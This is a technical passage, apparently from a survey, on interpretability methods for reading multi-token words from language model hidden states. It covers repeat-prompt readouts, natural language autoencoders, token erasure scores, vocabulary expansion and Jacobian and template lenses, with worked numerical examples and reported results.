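4. Let the model write what comes after "2)".
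5. Count a success only if the model writes un, h and appiness in that order. "Happiness" and "unhappy" both count as failures.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other layers.

The second run never receives the tokens "un" and "h", so it can get information about them only through the vector. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the insertion may add information that the vector didn't contain. For example, a model that received only "appiness" might output "happiness", because few English words end that way.

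The results suggest that such guesses aren't the main explanation. The hidden state contains the last token from the start, yet the success rate in Llama 2 7B rose sharply only around layers 3 and 4. It peaked at 64% for vectors from layers 5 to 7, much earlier than for artificially split words, and then declined. One possible reason for the early peak is that the repeat prompt takes the vector at the model's input, and vectors from later layers may be less like the model's usual inputs.

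These are the recovery rates for Llama 2 7B:

| Words | Readout | Best layer | At least one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token words, split artificially | Input embeddings | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Single-token words, misspelt | Input embeddings | about 40% | 66% |
| Multi-token words | Repeat prompt | 64% | 77.4% |

### Why "at least one layer" is too generous

In the last column, a word counts as recovered if the readout was correct at any layer. Kaplan and colleagues could count this way because they already knew the word. An investigator who doesn't know the word can't tell which layer's readout is correct.

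A wrong reading can look as plausible as a correct one to someone who has only the vectors. Ghandeharioun and colleagues read the last token of "Alexander the Great" with a prompt that asks for a description. Vectors from successive layers produced descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great.

Having many attempts also raises the score. Suppose a poor readout is right 5% of the time at each of 32 layers, independently. The chance that it is right at least once is

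1 − 0.95³² = 0.81

so it would score 81% by this measure. Real layers are not independent, because neighbouring ones tend to give similar readings, so the actual effect is smaller. The any-layer rate is still useful for a different purpose, which is to show that the model represents a known word somewhere. For reading unknown words, the single-layer rates of 80% and 64% are the relevant ones.

One partial solution is to restrict in advance which layers count. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) did this in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* when they tested Concept Lens, a method for reading phrases such as "black hole". They counted a success at any layer within a preset band of middle layers. They also calculated how well random rankings would do under the same rule, which shows how much of the score comes from having several attempts.

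Their results show another way that knowing the answer can inflate a method's success rate. Concept Lens proposes candidate phrases, then scores each against the hidden state. The test sentences only hinted at the phrase, and the method succeeded if it ranked the right one in the top ten. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates themselves, the success rate was 80.2% to 98.8%, depending on the model and the version of the method. When the method had to find the phrase itself, as it must when an investigator doesn't know the phrase, the rate was 23.1% to 61.9%.

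In the same paper, Gong, Huang and Wang took 500 words that are single tokens in five models and split each in two, such as air + port. Their method picked the right word 98.0% to 99.8% of the time, but it chose only among those 500 words, and the first piece alone was enough to pick the right one 29% to 58% of the time. The method also reads its vectors from a sentence *after* the word. The result is good evidence that the model keeps the word's identity, but it doesn't show how often a researcher could read an unknown word at its last token.

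### Words that the repeat prompt never recovered

The repeat prompt failed at every layer for 22.6% of the multi-token words. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's inner lexicon. Alternatively, the model may represent them but the prompt fails to extract them.

In a related experiment, Kaplan and colleagues recovered 72.9% of multi-token words from Wikipedia, 58.3% from biomedical abstracts and 16.0% from Arabic Wikipedia. These differences fit the first explanation, because Llama 2 has probably learned fewer of the specialized and Arabic words.

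But the readout may also work less well on these words. The model has to reproduce every token, so it has more chances to fail on words with more tokens. If it gets each token right 90% of the time, it will reproduce 73% of three-token words but only 43% of eight-token words, even if it represents them all equally well. A model that is weak in Arabic may also recognize a word but have trouble writing it.

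The model's expectations can also override the vector. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took the hidden state for "broccoli" from a text that described it as purple and inserted it into a question asking whether the colour was green or purple. The model answered "green", the usual colour. Across colour questions, answers were on average 18.84% less faithful when the model strongly expected one answer than when it didn't. The experiment tested attributes rather than spelling, but the model could replace a rare word with a common one in the same way.

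Their correction compares the model's scores with and without the inserted vector:

corrected logits = (1 + α) × inserted − α × ordinary

"Ordinary" means the scores when the prompt contains the actual word "broccoli" and no inserted vector. Suppose these scores are 3 for green and 0 for purple, and the inserted vector changes them to 3 and 2, so green still scores higher. With α = 1, the corrected scores are 2 × 3 − 3 = 3 for green and 2 × 2 − 0 = 4 for purple, so purple scores higher. The correction improved results by up to 33% in relative terms. It's harder to apply to an unknown word, since the ordinary prompt must contain that word. A researcher could try the word's last token instead, but Gong, Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

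Some of the failures are probably real, because Busigin and Pinter found that models sometimes fail to assemble even familiar words when the split is unusual. But 22.6% is the share of words that one prompt failed to recover, and the share that the model doesn't represent could be considerably smaller. Trying other prompts on the failed words would help separate those the model doesn't represent from those the first prompt missed.

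### The word being read and the words to come

A hidden state contains information about upcoming words as well as the current one, and a readout may return either. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied how far ahead this information goes in GPT-J. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and they asked whether the single hidden state at "in" already contains "York" as well as "New".

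They inserted this state into unrelated prompts, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and checked whether the model continued as it had in the original text. They also trained a prompt for each layer, made of ten vectors instead of words, adjusting the vectors until the continuations matched the original ones as closely as possible.

The trained prompt worked best, with accuracy about 25 percentage points higher, on average, than the best alternative method. At the best of the middle layers, it predicted the token after next with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline based only on which tokens tend to follow each other. This result is also relevant to the unrecovered words, because it shows that a hidden state can contain information that a hand-written prompt fails to extract.

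The 48% accuracy applies only to fairly favourable conditions. Pal and colleagues tested places where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token, and their method had "New" in its input when it predicted "York". Accuracy also varied with GPT-J's confidence, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%.

A researcher who can see the text can usually tell easily whether a readout matches the word just processed or the next one, but the two are easier to confuse inside a split word. At "un", the model hasn't processed the remaining tokens of the word yet, so a readout of "unhappiness" there is a prediction from context and isn't evidence of detokenization.

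When it is hard to tell whether a reading is the current word or what the model was about to write, a researcher can put the same word into several contexts that lead to different continuations. A reading that stays the same is more likely to be the current word. The wording of the prompt also matters, because "Repeat this word" is a request for the current word, while "tell me more about" can also produce what the model was about to write.

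### Decoders that write free text

Newer methods describe a hidden state in sentences instead of returning one word. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about hidden states given as input. In one example, an oracle identified the secret word "tree" from the hidden states of a model that had learned to hint at the word without ever saying it. Training on more varied tasks made the oracles better.

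*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may also reach the right answer indirectly, by reconstructing the surrounding text from the hidden state and then working out the answer from that text. This is a problem if the researcher wants to know what the model itself has inferred, but not if they only want to know which word the text contains.

Oracles need training examples with known answers. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, describe them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns a hidden state h into a text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector ĥ. The two models first learn from summaries of the source texts, and further training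 then rewards them for making ĥ close to h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. If the hidden states have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.125, the FVE is 1 − 0.125 / 0.5, or 0.75. The NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

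This score doesn't measure whether the explanation is true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested that separately for four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Another language model used only the explanation to classify the source text (by topic or tense, for example) and to pick its true continuation from ten options. A second judge compared each claim in the explanation with the source text. All figures are percentages.

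| Model | Classification accuracy | Continuation accuracy | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 |

An explanation can do well on the first two tests and badly on the third because picking from a short list only requires the gist. The last column probably overstates how much of the NLAs' output is made up, because the judge compared claims only with the text up to the point where the hidden state came from. A correct statement about what the model was about to write could therefore count as unsupported.

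Some claims are clearly false, though, and names seem especially prone to error. One source text gives Jonn Hart as the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation from the NLA for Qwen correctly noted that the text gives someone's real name, but it included three wrong names: "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two contain a little of the spelling of "Grizzell".

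Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but Lek and colleagues, who retrained NLAs for three open models, found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between the FVE and an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects, so these figures don't measure the increase in unsupported claims alone.

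Lek and colleagues explain that the training rewards any text that helps to reconstruct the vector, even if it is false, and can fail to reward a true statement. Suppose the vector is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the explanation correctly describes it as horizontal. The two remaining candidates average to zero, like the original four, so the reconstructor's best guess is no more accurate and the explanation gets no extra reward. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor uses the explanation to help remove noise from a vector, which rewards the explanation for ruling out candidates. Flow-NLA slowed the growth in unsupported claims and kept most of the gains in usefulness.

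A text can also identify a hidden state without describing it correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar decoder by Chalnev, whose explanations picked out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same hidden states more accurately than the decoder. If a decoder always wrote "Ellzell" for the vector of "Grizzell", and for no other vector, it would identify the vector but give the wrong word. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

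Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than names and quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. For a split word, the tokens to compare are its last token and the ones after it. Deleting a claim and checking whether the reconstruction got worse gave only weak evidence of whether the claim was true.

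The choice of layer may add to the problem with names. The NLAs in the main evaluations of the Claude models read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. In Llama 2 7B, that would be around layer 21, well past the layers where Kaplan and colleagues' two readouts worked best. A free-text decoder is therefore most useful for suggesting a topic or some candidate words, which the researcher can check at an earlier layer with the repeat prompt or the input embeddings.

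## Listing the words a model treats as single units

The readouts in the previous section start from a position where the researcher knows that a word ends. To list a model's implicit vocabulary (the words and phrases it appears to treat as units), a researcher also has to find the units. These may include names such as "Neil Young" and idioms such as "break a leg", so a dictionary isn't enough. Feucht and colleagues developed a method that needs only the model's weights and a collection of ordinary texts. It looks for a change in hidden states at the end of a unit.

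### Token erasure

The method relies on linear probes that recover individual tokens from a hidden state. Each probe works at one layer and one offset i, where 0 is the current token, −1 the previous one and 1 the next. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for offsets from −3 to 1 at every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 428,000 tokens from the Pile.

Feucht and colleagues report on their project page that, at the last token of a name, both the current token and the preceding ones became much harder to recover from the hidden state by around layer 10. They call this effect token erasure. They had expected the hidden state there to store the earlier tokens, so that a probe could recover "Star" from the state at "Wars". The last tokens of multi-token words such as "intermittent" also showed erasure.

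Two comparisons link the effect to the ends of units. The drop was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of a name. When the name was a single token, the probes recovered the token *before* it nearly 100% of the time. Feucht and colleagues also found that the names and the other test sequences were about equally rare in the training text, so the drop is unlikely to be due to the probes having seen too few names in training.

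"Erasure" here means only that a linear probe trained on ordinary text can no longer recover the token. The information may remain in another form. Kaplan and colleagues used a repeat prompt to recover most multi-token words from the last token's hidden state at layers 5 to 7, so those states still contained enough information to spell the words.

### The erasure score

The erasure score measures how strongly a span of tokens shows this effect. For a span of n tokens from position p to position q, it is

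score = ( δ(q, 0) + sum of s(t, i) × δ(t, i) ) / (1 + 2n)

The sum covers every position t in the span and the offsets −1 and −2. The drop δ(t, i) is the probability that the layer 1 probe gives the correct token at t + i, minus the probability that the layer 9 probe gives it. The sign s(t, i) is +1 if that token is inside the span and −1 if it comes before it. The separate term δ(q, 0) is the drop for the last token itself.

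For example, Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Calgary" into ▁Cal, g and ary. Suppose the text is "go to Calgary" and the probes give these invented probabilities:

| Hidden state at | Token to recover | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Drop | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ary | ary | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | + |
| ary | g | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | + |
| ary | ▁Cal | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | + |
| g | ▁Cal | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | + |
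| g | ▁to | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | − |
| ▁Cal | ▁to | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | − |
| ▁Cal | ▁go | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | − |

The score for "Calgary" is (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1) / 7, or 0.33.

A span that is too short scores lower because some erased tokens lie outside it. For g + ary, the two drops for ▁Cal are subtracted, and the score is (0.7 + 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.1) / 5, or 0.06. A span that is too long adds terms with little erasure. If the two new drops at ▁to are also 0.1 each, "to Calgary" scores 2.5 / 9, or 0.28.

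The score also depends on tokens outside the span. In a three-token span, only four of the seven terms concern tokens inside it, so complete erasure inside and no change outside would give 4/7, or 0.57. One of the top results for Llama 2, "lower case", is listed as three tokens long and scores 0.74. Part of that score must therefore come from earlier tokens that became easier to recover between layers 1 and 9.

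### Dividing a text into units

The algorithm for finding units is simple:

1. Score every possible span in a document, including single tokens. A document of 500 tokens has 125,250 spans.
2. Accept the span with the highest score.
3. Accept the next-highest span that doesn't overlap any accepted span, and continue until the accepted spans cover the document.
4. Do the same for the other documents. List every multi-token span that the algorithm accepted more than once, with its average score.

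In the example, the algorithm accepts "Calgary" before "to Calgary" and g + ary, and then rejects both because they overlap it.

The score needs only six probes per model, for three offsets at each of two layers. Feucht and colleagues report that each probe took six to eight hours to train on one RTX A6000 graphics card, so training all six on one card would take 36 to 48 hours.

They chose layer 9 for the second measurement after looking at the probe results. With that layer, the method found 1.6% of multi-token words, compared with 0.2–0.3% when they used layers 5, 13, 17 and 21. Precision hardly changed. This isolated peak is surprising if the information fades gradually, so it's worth repeating the comparison for any new model rather than reusing layer 9.

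### What the method finds

Feucht and colleagues ran the algorithm on 500 Wikipedia articles and 500 documents from the Pile. They compared the units it listed with two reference sets from the same texts: multi-token words, found by splitting at spaces, and multi-token names, found by a name-recognition program. Precision is the percentage of listed units that are in the reference set, and recall is the percentage of the reference set that the algorithm listed.

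| Model | Text | Units listed | Words: precision / recall | Names: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Wikipedia | 1,808 | 30.6 / 1.6 | 14.3 / 1.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Pile | 1,658 | 29.6 / 1.7 | 8.0 / 1.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Wikipedia | 892 | 4.4 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Pile | 819 | 2.3 / 0.1 | 1.2 / 0.1 |

For Llama 2 on Wikipedia, these figures imply that the method listed about 550 of roughly 35,000 multi-token words. The share is low partly because of how the comparison was made. A word that occurs only once can't qualify for the list, and splitting at spaces leaves punctuation attached, so a listed "twists" wouldn't match "twists," in the reference set.

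But the method also misses words that it could have found. In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, it correctly joined the pieces of "dramatic" (0.58), "twists" (0.56) and "silences" (0.20), but not those of "compositions", "improvisations" and "hesitations". So a word's absence from the list is almost no evidence that the model doesn't treat it as a unit.

Feucht and colleagues report that 44.9% of Llama 2's Wikipedia units are words or names. This is the sum of the two precisions, which counts a one-word name such as "Kuwait" twice if it is in both reference sets, so the true share is probably lower. Their figure for the Pile, 29.68%, seems to cover words only, since the corresponding sum is 37.6%.

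The lists for Llama 2 contain many plausible units, such as "Mediterranean", "northernmost", "intermittently", "North Dakota" and "Czech Republic". They also contain fragments, including "enn State" (from "Penn State"), "liquid cry" (presumably from "liquid crystal") and "0 Women", as well as a row of 72 equals signs.

The lists for Llama 3 consist mostly of longer phrases and pieces of computer code. Some phrases make sense as units, such as "Royal Navy", "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". Others start or stop in odd places, such as "an unincorpor" and "age of the United Kingdom". In an article about a Paralympic swimmer, the highest-scoring span was "Australian Institute" for Llama 2 and "After the Games she commented" for Llama 3, including the full stop before it and the quotation mark after it.

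Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 has larger units because its tokenizer has four times as many entries and already keeps more words whole. This is plausible, but the results could also mean that the score works poorly on Llama 3. They acknowledge that there is no authoritative list of a model's units to check against, so a high score could reflect either a real unit or an error in the method.

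The token counts in the published lists may also be too high by one. The list for Llama 3 gives "of New South Wales" five tokens, although the model's tokenizer very probably keeps all four words whole. If the counts are one too high, some entries listed as two tokens, such as "storm" and "iron", may be single tokens and shouldn't be on the list.

### Evidence from other studies

Concurrent work by Kaplan and colleagues supports the idea that models have an implicit vocabulary. Their attention measurements also fit with erasure, because after the first few layers, the last token of a split word attends less to the preceding token than a single-token word does. But they recovered words with other methods, so their results don't show whether boundaries based on the erasure score are in the right places.

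Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, found that models also assemble parts of a word before assembling the whole word. In one example, the tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into L, ay and la. Using a repeat prompt like the one in the previous section, they recovered "Lay" from the hidden state at "ay" in the first layer, and "Layla" from the hidden state at "la" in the fifth. They found the same pattern in several languages, including English and Gujarati.

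This finding makes the erasure lists harder to judge. A fragment such as "Rebell", which is on the Wikipedia list for Llama 2, may be a real intermediate unit on the way to "Rebellion" rather than a mistake. If so, comparing the list with whole words and names understates its accuracy. A researcher who wants only whole words can filter the list against the text, keeping spans that start and end at word boundaries.

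### Giving a recovered word its own entry

Researchers can test a recovered word through vocabulary expansion, which adds new entries to a trained model's vocabulary. If the hidden state at the end of "unhappiness" represents the whole word, they should be able to turn it into a new entry that the model can process and generate as one token. The entry needs a row in both the input embedding matrix and the output matrix.

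Kaplan and colleagues created these rows in three steps:

1. **Find the vector.** They applied a repeat prompt to the hidden state at the word's last token, layer by layer, and took the vector r from the earliest layer at which the model repeated the word. They left out words that the model never repeated. Trying every layer is reasonable here, because the researcher needs only one vector that works.
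2. **Convert it.** Hidden states and vocabulary rows are arranged differently, so they fitted two rotations for each layer, T_E for the input matrix and T_U for the output matrix. They fitted these only on tokens that already had entries, by finding the rotation that best aligned each token's hidden state with its own row. The first versions of the new rows are ê = T_E r and û = T_U r.
3. **Refine it.** The final rows are e = ê + W_E ê and u = û + W_U û. The matrices W_E and W_U start at zero, and a short training run adjusts them while the rest of the model stays fixed.

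The method involves training, though Kaplan and colleagues describe it as free of fine-tuning because the model's original weights don't change. In Llama 2 7B, the two refinement matrices together contain about 34 million trainable numbers (2 × 4,096²). The paper gives the length of the training run as 20 million tokens, but also as 10,000 sequences of 512 tokens, which is only about 5 million.

They tested the method on English Wikipedia, biomedical abstracts and Arabic Wikipedia. As a baseline, they gave new words the same training but started each one from the average of its tokens' existing rows. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was correct, in per cent.

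| What counts as correct | Model | English | Biomedical | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New words: the new token | Averaged rows | 7.1 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| | Hidden states | 17.1 | 18.0 | 40.2 |
| New words: the new token or the word's original first token | Original model | 32.2 | 28.0 | 41.3 |
| | Averaged rows | 17.8 | 17.1 | 11.9 |
| | Hidden states | 28.4 | 25.9 | 41.4 |
| All tokens | Original model | 52.2 | 51.7 | 53.5 |
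| | Averaged rows | 47.3 | 47.9 | 21.1 |
| | Hidden states | 51.9 | 51.1 | 53.2 |

The first two rows test the new entries as *outputs*. In English, the expanded model correctly chose the new token 17.1% of the time. The original model got the first token of the same words right 32.2% of the time, but this is easier because a first token such as "un" fits many words.

The Arabic result looks much better, but the selection of words may explain part of the difference. Kaplan and colleagues added Arabic words only if they occurred at least 50 times in the test text, but included English words that occurred once. Frequent words are usually easier to predict.

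The last three rows also test the entries as *inputs*, because the expanded model reads the new tokens wherever those words occur in the text. Overall accuracy was only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points lower than the original model's. However, many predictions don't directly follow a new word, so this average could hide a larger drop immediately after new words.

Encoding the texts took 10.5% to 14.5% fewer tokens with the expanded vocabularies.

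### Choosing entries for under-served scripts

The savings can be much larger in languages that the tokenizer splits heavily. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tokenizer allocates its entries in proportion to the original training text, so languages added later need many more tokens per word.

Mehta and colleagues measured this for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, using the same texts in 111 languages. Odia, an Indian language with its own script, needed about ten times as many tokens as English, although the texts had a similar number of characters. Hindi needed over four times as many as English. A language's script predicted the number of tokens better than the amount of available training data did.

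The usual way to choose new vocabulary entries is to continue BPE on text in the target language, which adds the most frequent combinations. Mehta and colleagues compared this with Kaplan and colleagues' method, which adds only words that the repeat prompt can recover. For five languages whose words are heavily split, adding recoverable words gave a better balance between reducing the number of tokens and preserving accuracy. With 10,000 training sequences, BPE sometimes reduced the number of tokens more, but the model's performance fell by more than 60% in some languages.

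They also compared ways of creating the new rows, using the same set of recoverable words each time. Rows made from hidden states worked best for most languages in non-Latin scripts, beating the alternatives by about 20 points in several. Averaging the rows of a word's tokens worked best for languages in the Latin alphabet. Rows made from hidden states did poorly for languages the model doesn't officially support, probably because the model had learned too little about them to form good word representations.

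A small sample of text contains few distinct words, many of them rare, which limits how much adding only whole words can help. Mehta and colleagues' own method, FragMend, therefore also adds parts of words that the repeat prompt can recover, such as "Lay" in "Layla". From 1,000 training sequences, it often found two to three times as many entries as the whole-word method and roughly halved the number of extra tokens that Odia needs.

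Parts of words create a new problem, since the same part can occur in several words and have a different hidden state in each. For example, "the" occurs in both "they" and "either". Mehta and colleagues tried averaging these vectors and taking the one from the earliest successful layer. They also tried excluding entries shorter than three characters and, where an entry was also a complete word, preferring the vector from the complete word. These are some of the scores on a reading-comprehension test, in per cent, with the earliest-layer vector in every column:

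| Language | No other rules | With minimum length | With minimum length and whole-word preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 89.9 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| Hindi | 63.3 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Gujarati | 55.0 | 68.2 | 68.9 |
| Odia | 49.0 | 62.5 | 63.0 |
| Burmese | 54.4 | 62.1 | 61.6 |
| Southern Sotho | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 |

The minimum length made by far the largest difference and used only about 1% more tokens. The other choices had small effects. With all three rules, FragMend saved more tokens than the whole-word method without reducing accuracy for Gujarati, Hindi and Serbian, and with a small loss of accuracy for Odia and Burmese. Accuracy fell more consistently in languages that the model doesn't support, such as Southern Sotho and Amharic.

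### What a working entry proves

If an entry works, the model can use one vector in place of several tokens. Kaplan and colleagues also compared entries that started from hidden states with entries that started from averaged rows. Both received the same training, and those that started from hidden states did much better, so the hidden state contributes something useful.

A working entry doesn't prove that the original model treated the word as a unit, because the refinement may be part of why the entry works. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns can move up to 4,096 independent vectors to any positions, so with fewer new words than that, training could in principle have learned each entry separately. Mehta and colleagues also trained the embeddings after adding the entries.

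An entry can also work without coming from a hidden state. Averaged rows worked best for languages in the Latin alphabet, and *Vocab Diet* (2026) adds words through vector arithmetic while keeping the main model fixed. So a working entry for an English word is weak evidence that the model had already assembled that word. The evidence is stronger for a language such as Odia if the hidden state works and the averaged row doesn't.

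A model can also fail the repeat prompt for a word it represents. Mehta and colleagues found that larger versions of Qwen3.5 generally yielded more usable entries, but the 4-billion-parameter version was an exception. It tended to write out its reasoning instead of repeating the word, so it failed the prompt whether or not it represented the word.

To test a word from an erasure list, a researcher can skip the refinement and replace the word's tokens with the converted vector ê in several sentences. The model's next-token predictions should stay close to those it makes after the original tokens, and closer than when the average of the tokens' rows replaces them. Running the same test on accidental spans such as "liquid cry" would show whether the test distinguishes words from other familiar sequences. If those spans do equally well, the test is weak evidence of which sequences the model treats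 as words.

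## Building readout directions for whole words

The logit lens has one direction for each vocabulary entry, so it cannot return "photosynthesis" if the tokenizer splits that word. A researcher can guess the word from a fragment that has an entry, or build a new direction for the whole word from the model's hidden states.

### Guessing the word from a fragment

The cheapest method needs only the tokenizer and a dictionary. Suppose a lens ranks the token phot near the top:

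1. Check whether the token has a leading space. Without one, it may come from the middle of a word.
2. List the dictionary words that begin with these letters, such as "photo", "photon", "photogenic" and "photosynthesis".
3. Run each word through the tokenizer and keep those whose first token is phot. If "photo" has its own entry, for example, it drops out, along with any word that the tokenizer splits into photo and something else.
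4. Choose among the remaining words by how well they fit the text.

Step 3 can shorten the list but may still leave several words. If the tokenizer splits "photon" into phot + on and "photosynthesis" into phot + osynthesis, the fragment phot fits both words equally well. Always choosing the more frequent word would give the same answer whether the text is about lasers or leaves.

A fragment that is also a complete word is even harder to interpret. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that their lens ranked "black" and "ext" at the top in a test scenario about blackmail. Gong and colleagues, who developed Concept Lens, found "black" in eighth place when Llama 3.1 8B read a description of a black hole. The same token could also mean the colour.

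Other fragments and the surrounding text help narrow the options. In the first example, "ext" probably begins "extortion", which makes "blackmail" more likely. When Gong and colleagues gave five models the prompt and the correct first token of a hidden phrase, the models completed the phrase correctly 89.9% of the time. But given only the prompt, the models still included the right phrase among their candidates in 43% to 71% of cases. A completed fragment can therefore look convincing even when most of the information came from the text rather than the hidden state.

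### The Jacobian lens

The fragments in both examples came from the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced. The logit lens applies the output matrix directly to a hidden state from a middle layer, but the Jacobian lens first multiplies that state by a matrix that approximates the effect of the remaining layers.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. If a researcher slightly changes one number in the hidden state at layer l, the numbers in the final hidden state change too, and the Jacobian records by how much. A change at position t can affect the final hidden state at that position and at every later position t′. The lens averages the Jacobians over all these pairs of positions and over many prompts:

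J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

scores = softmax( W_U · norm( J_l h_l ) )

If J_l were the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

For example, suppose hidden states have two numbers. In one prompt the Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), and in another it has rows (0, 1) and (1, −1). The average has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), because the last entries, 1 and −1, cancel out. This matrix turns the hidden state (3, 1) into (1, 3). If the output matrix has rows (1, 0) for "sun" and (0, 1) for "leaf", then (ignoring normalisation) the logit lens gives "sun" a score of 3 and "leaf" a score of 1, while the Jacobian lens gives "sun" 1 and "leaf" 3.

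The averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context, so the score estimates how strongly a hidden state would generally incline the model to say a token, either immediately or later. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 128-token prompts from text similar to the model's training data. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

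They compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens, which trains a conversion for each layer to predict the model's final output. The Jacobian lens was better at finding concepts that the model used but didn't output, with as few as 10 prompts. An attempt to show an advantage over the logit lens in GPT-2 failed (see the next section).

*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, compares the logit lens with the Jacobian lens on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24, and "legs" and "claws" followed at layer 25.

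The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. If that holds for Llama 2 7B, the noisy layers would be roughly 0 to 10, which include the layers where the repeat prompt recovered multi-token words best. The lens is therefore better suited to concepts in the middle layers than to words the model has just assembled.

### Why the Jacobian lens can't name a split word

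Each token's direction is its row of the matrix W_U J_l, so a word without a row in W_U has no direction.

Extending the method to "blackmail" would require the gradient of the whole word's probability. But the model gives a probability for "mail" after "black" only once it has received "black" as input, so the researcher would have to generate "black" and feed it in before measuring the probability of "mail".

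Combining the directions of a word's tokens doesn't solve the problem. Gong and colleagues point out that a sum or mean ignores order, so "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same direction. Gurnee and colleagues tried averaging the tokens' scores instead, but this didn't help either.

Improved lenses for single tokens also score only vocabulary entries. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a Hugging Face page with ready-made lenses for eight models, includes the R-lens, which gives cleaner readings in early layers. It holds some factors constant when calculating gradients, such as the scale in each normalisation step. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) reduces the size of trained lenses. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, each lens has about 0.5 million trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. This reduction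 made it possible to fit 482 lenses to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

### Building a template for each word

The appendix of the paper by Gurnee and colleagues describes a method that replaces gradients with examples. They call it the template lens. It works as follows:

1. Choose the words. Their list had about 12,700 common words.
2. For each word, write short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. Claude wrote these passages, with instructions to vary the topic, framing and style and never to use the word itself.
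3. Run the model on the passages and save the hidden state at the last position of each one.
4. Average the hidden states for each word w to get its mean, μ_w.
5. Subtract the overall mean μ (centring) and multiply by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ (whitening):

   t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

6. To read a new hidden state, take its dot product with every template t_w from the same layer and rank the words.

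The covariance matrix records how much each number in the hidden states varies across the passages and how the numbers vary together. Whitening gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the word.

Suppose each hidden state has two uncorrelated components with variances of 4 and 1, and the hidden states before "photosynthesis" differ from the overall mean by (2, 1) on average. With λ = 0, whitening divides each difference by its variance, so the template is (2/4, 1/1), or (0.5, 1).

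Whitening can keep an unrelated state from outscoring a typical one. For example, if hidden states are measured from the overall mean, a typical state before "photosynthesis" might be (2, 1), while a state unrelated to the word might be (3, 0). Without whitening, the direction is (2, 1), and the unrelated state scores 6 while the typical one scores 5. With whitening, the template is (0.5, 1), and the unrelated state scores 1.5 while the typical one scores 2.

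The ridge term λ prevents division by very small variances. If a third number had a variance of 0.0001 and happened to differ by 0.01, its entry in the template would be 0.01 / 0.0001, or 100, which is much larger than the other two. With λ = 0.01, that entry would be about 1, and the others would barely change.

Because the passages stop just before the word, a template represents the model's hidden state when it is about to output the word. Reading the current word at its last token would probably require templates built from hidden states at that token.

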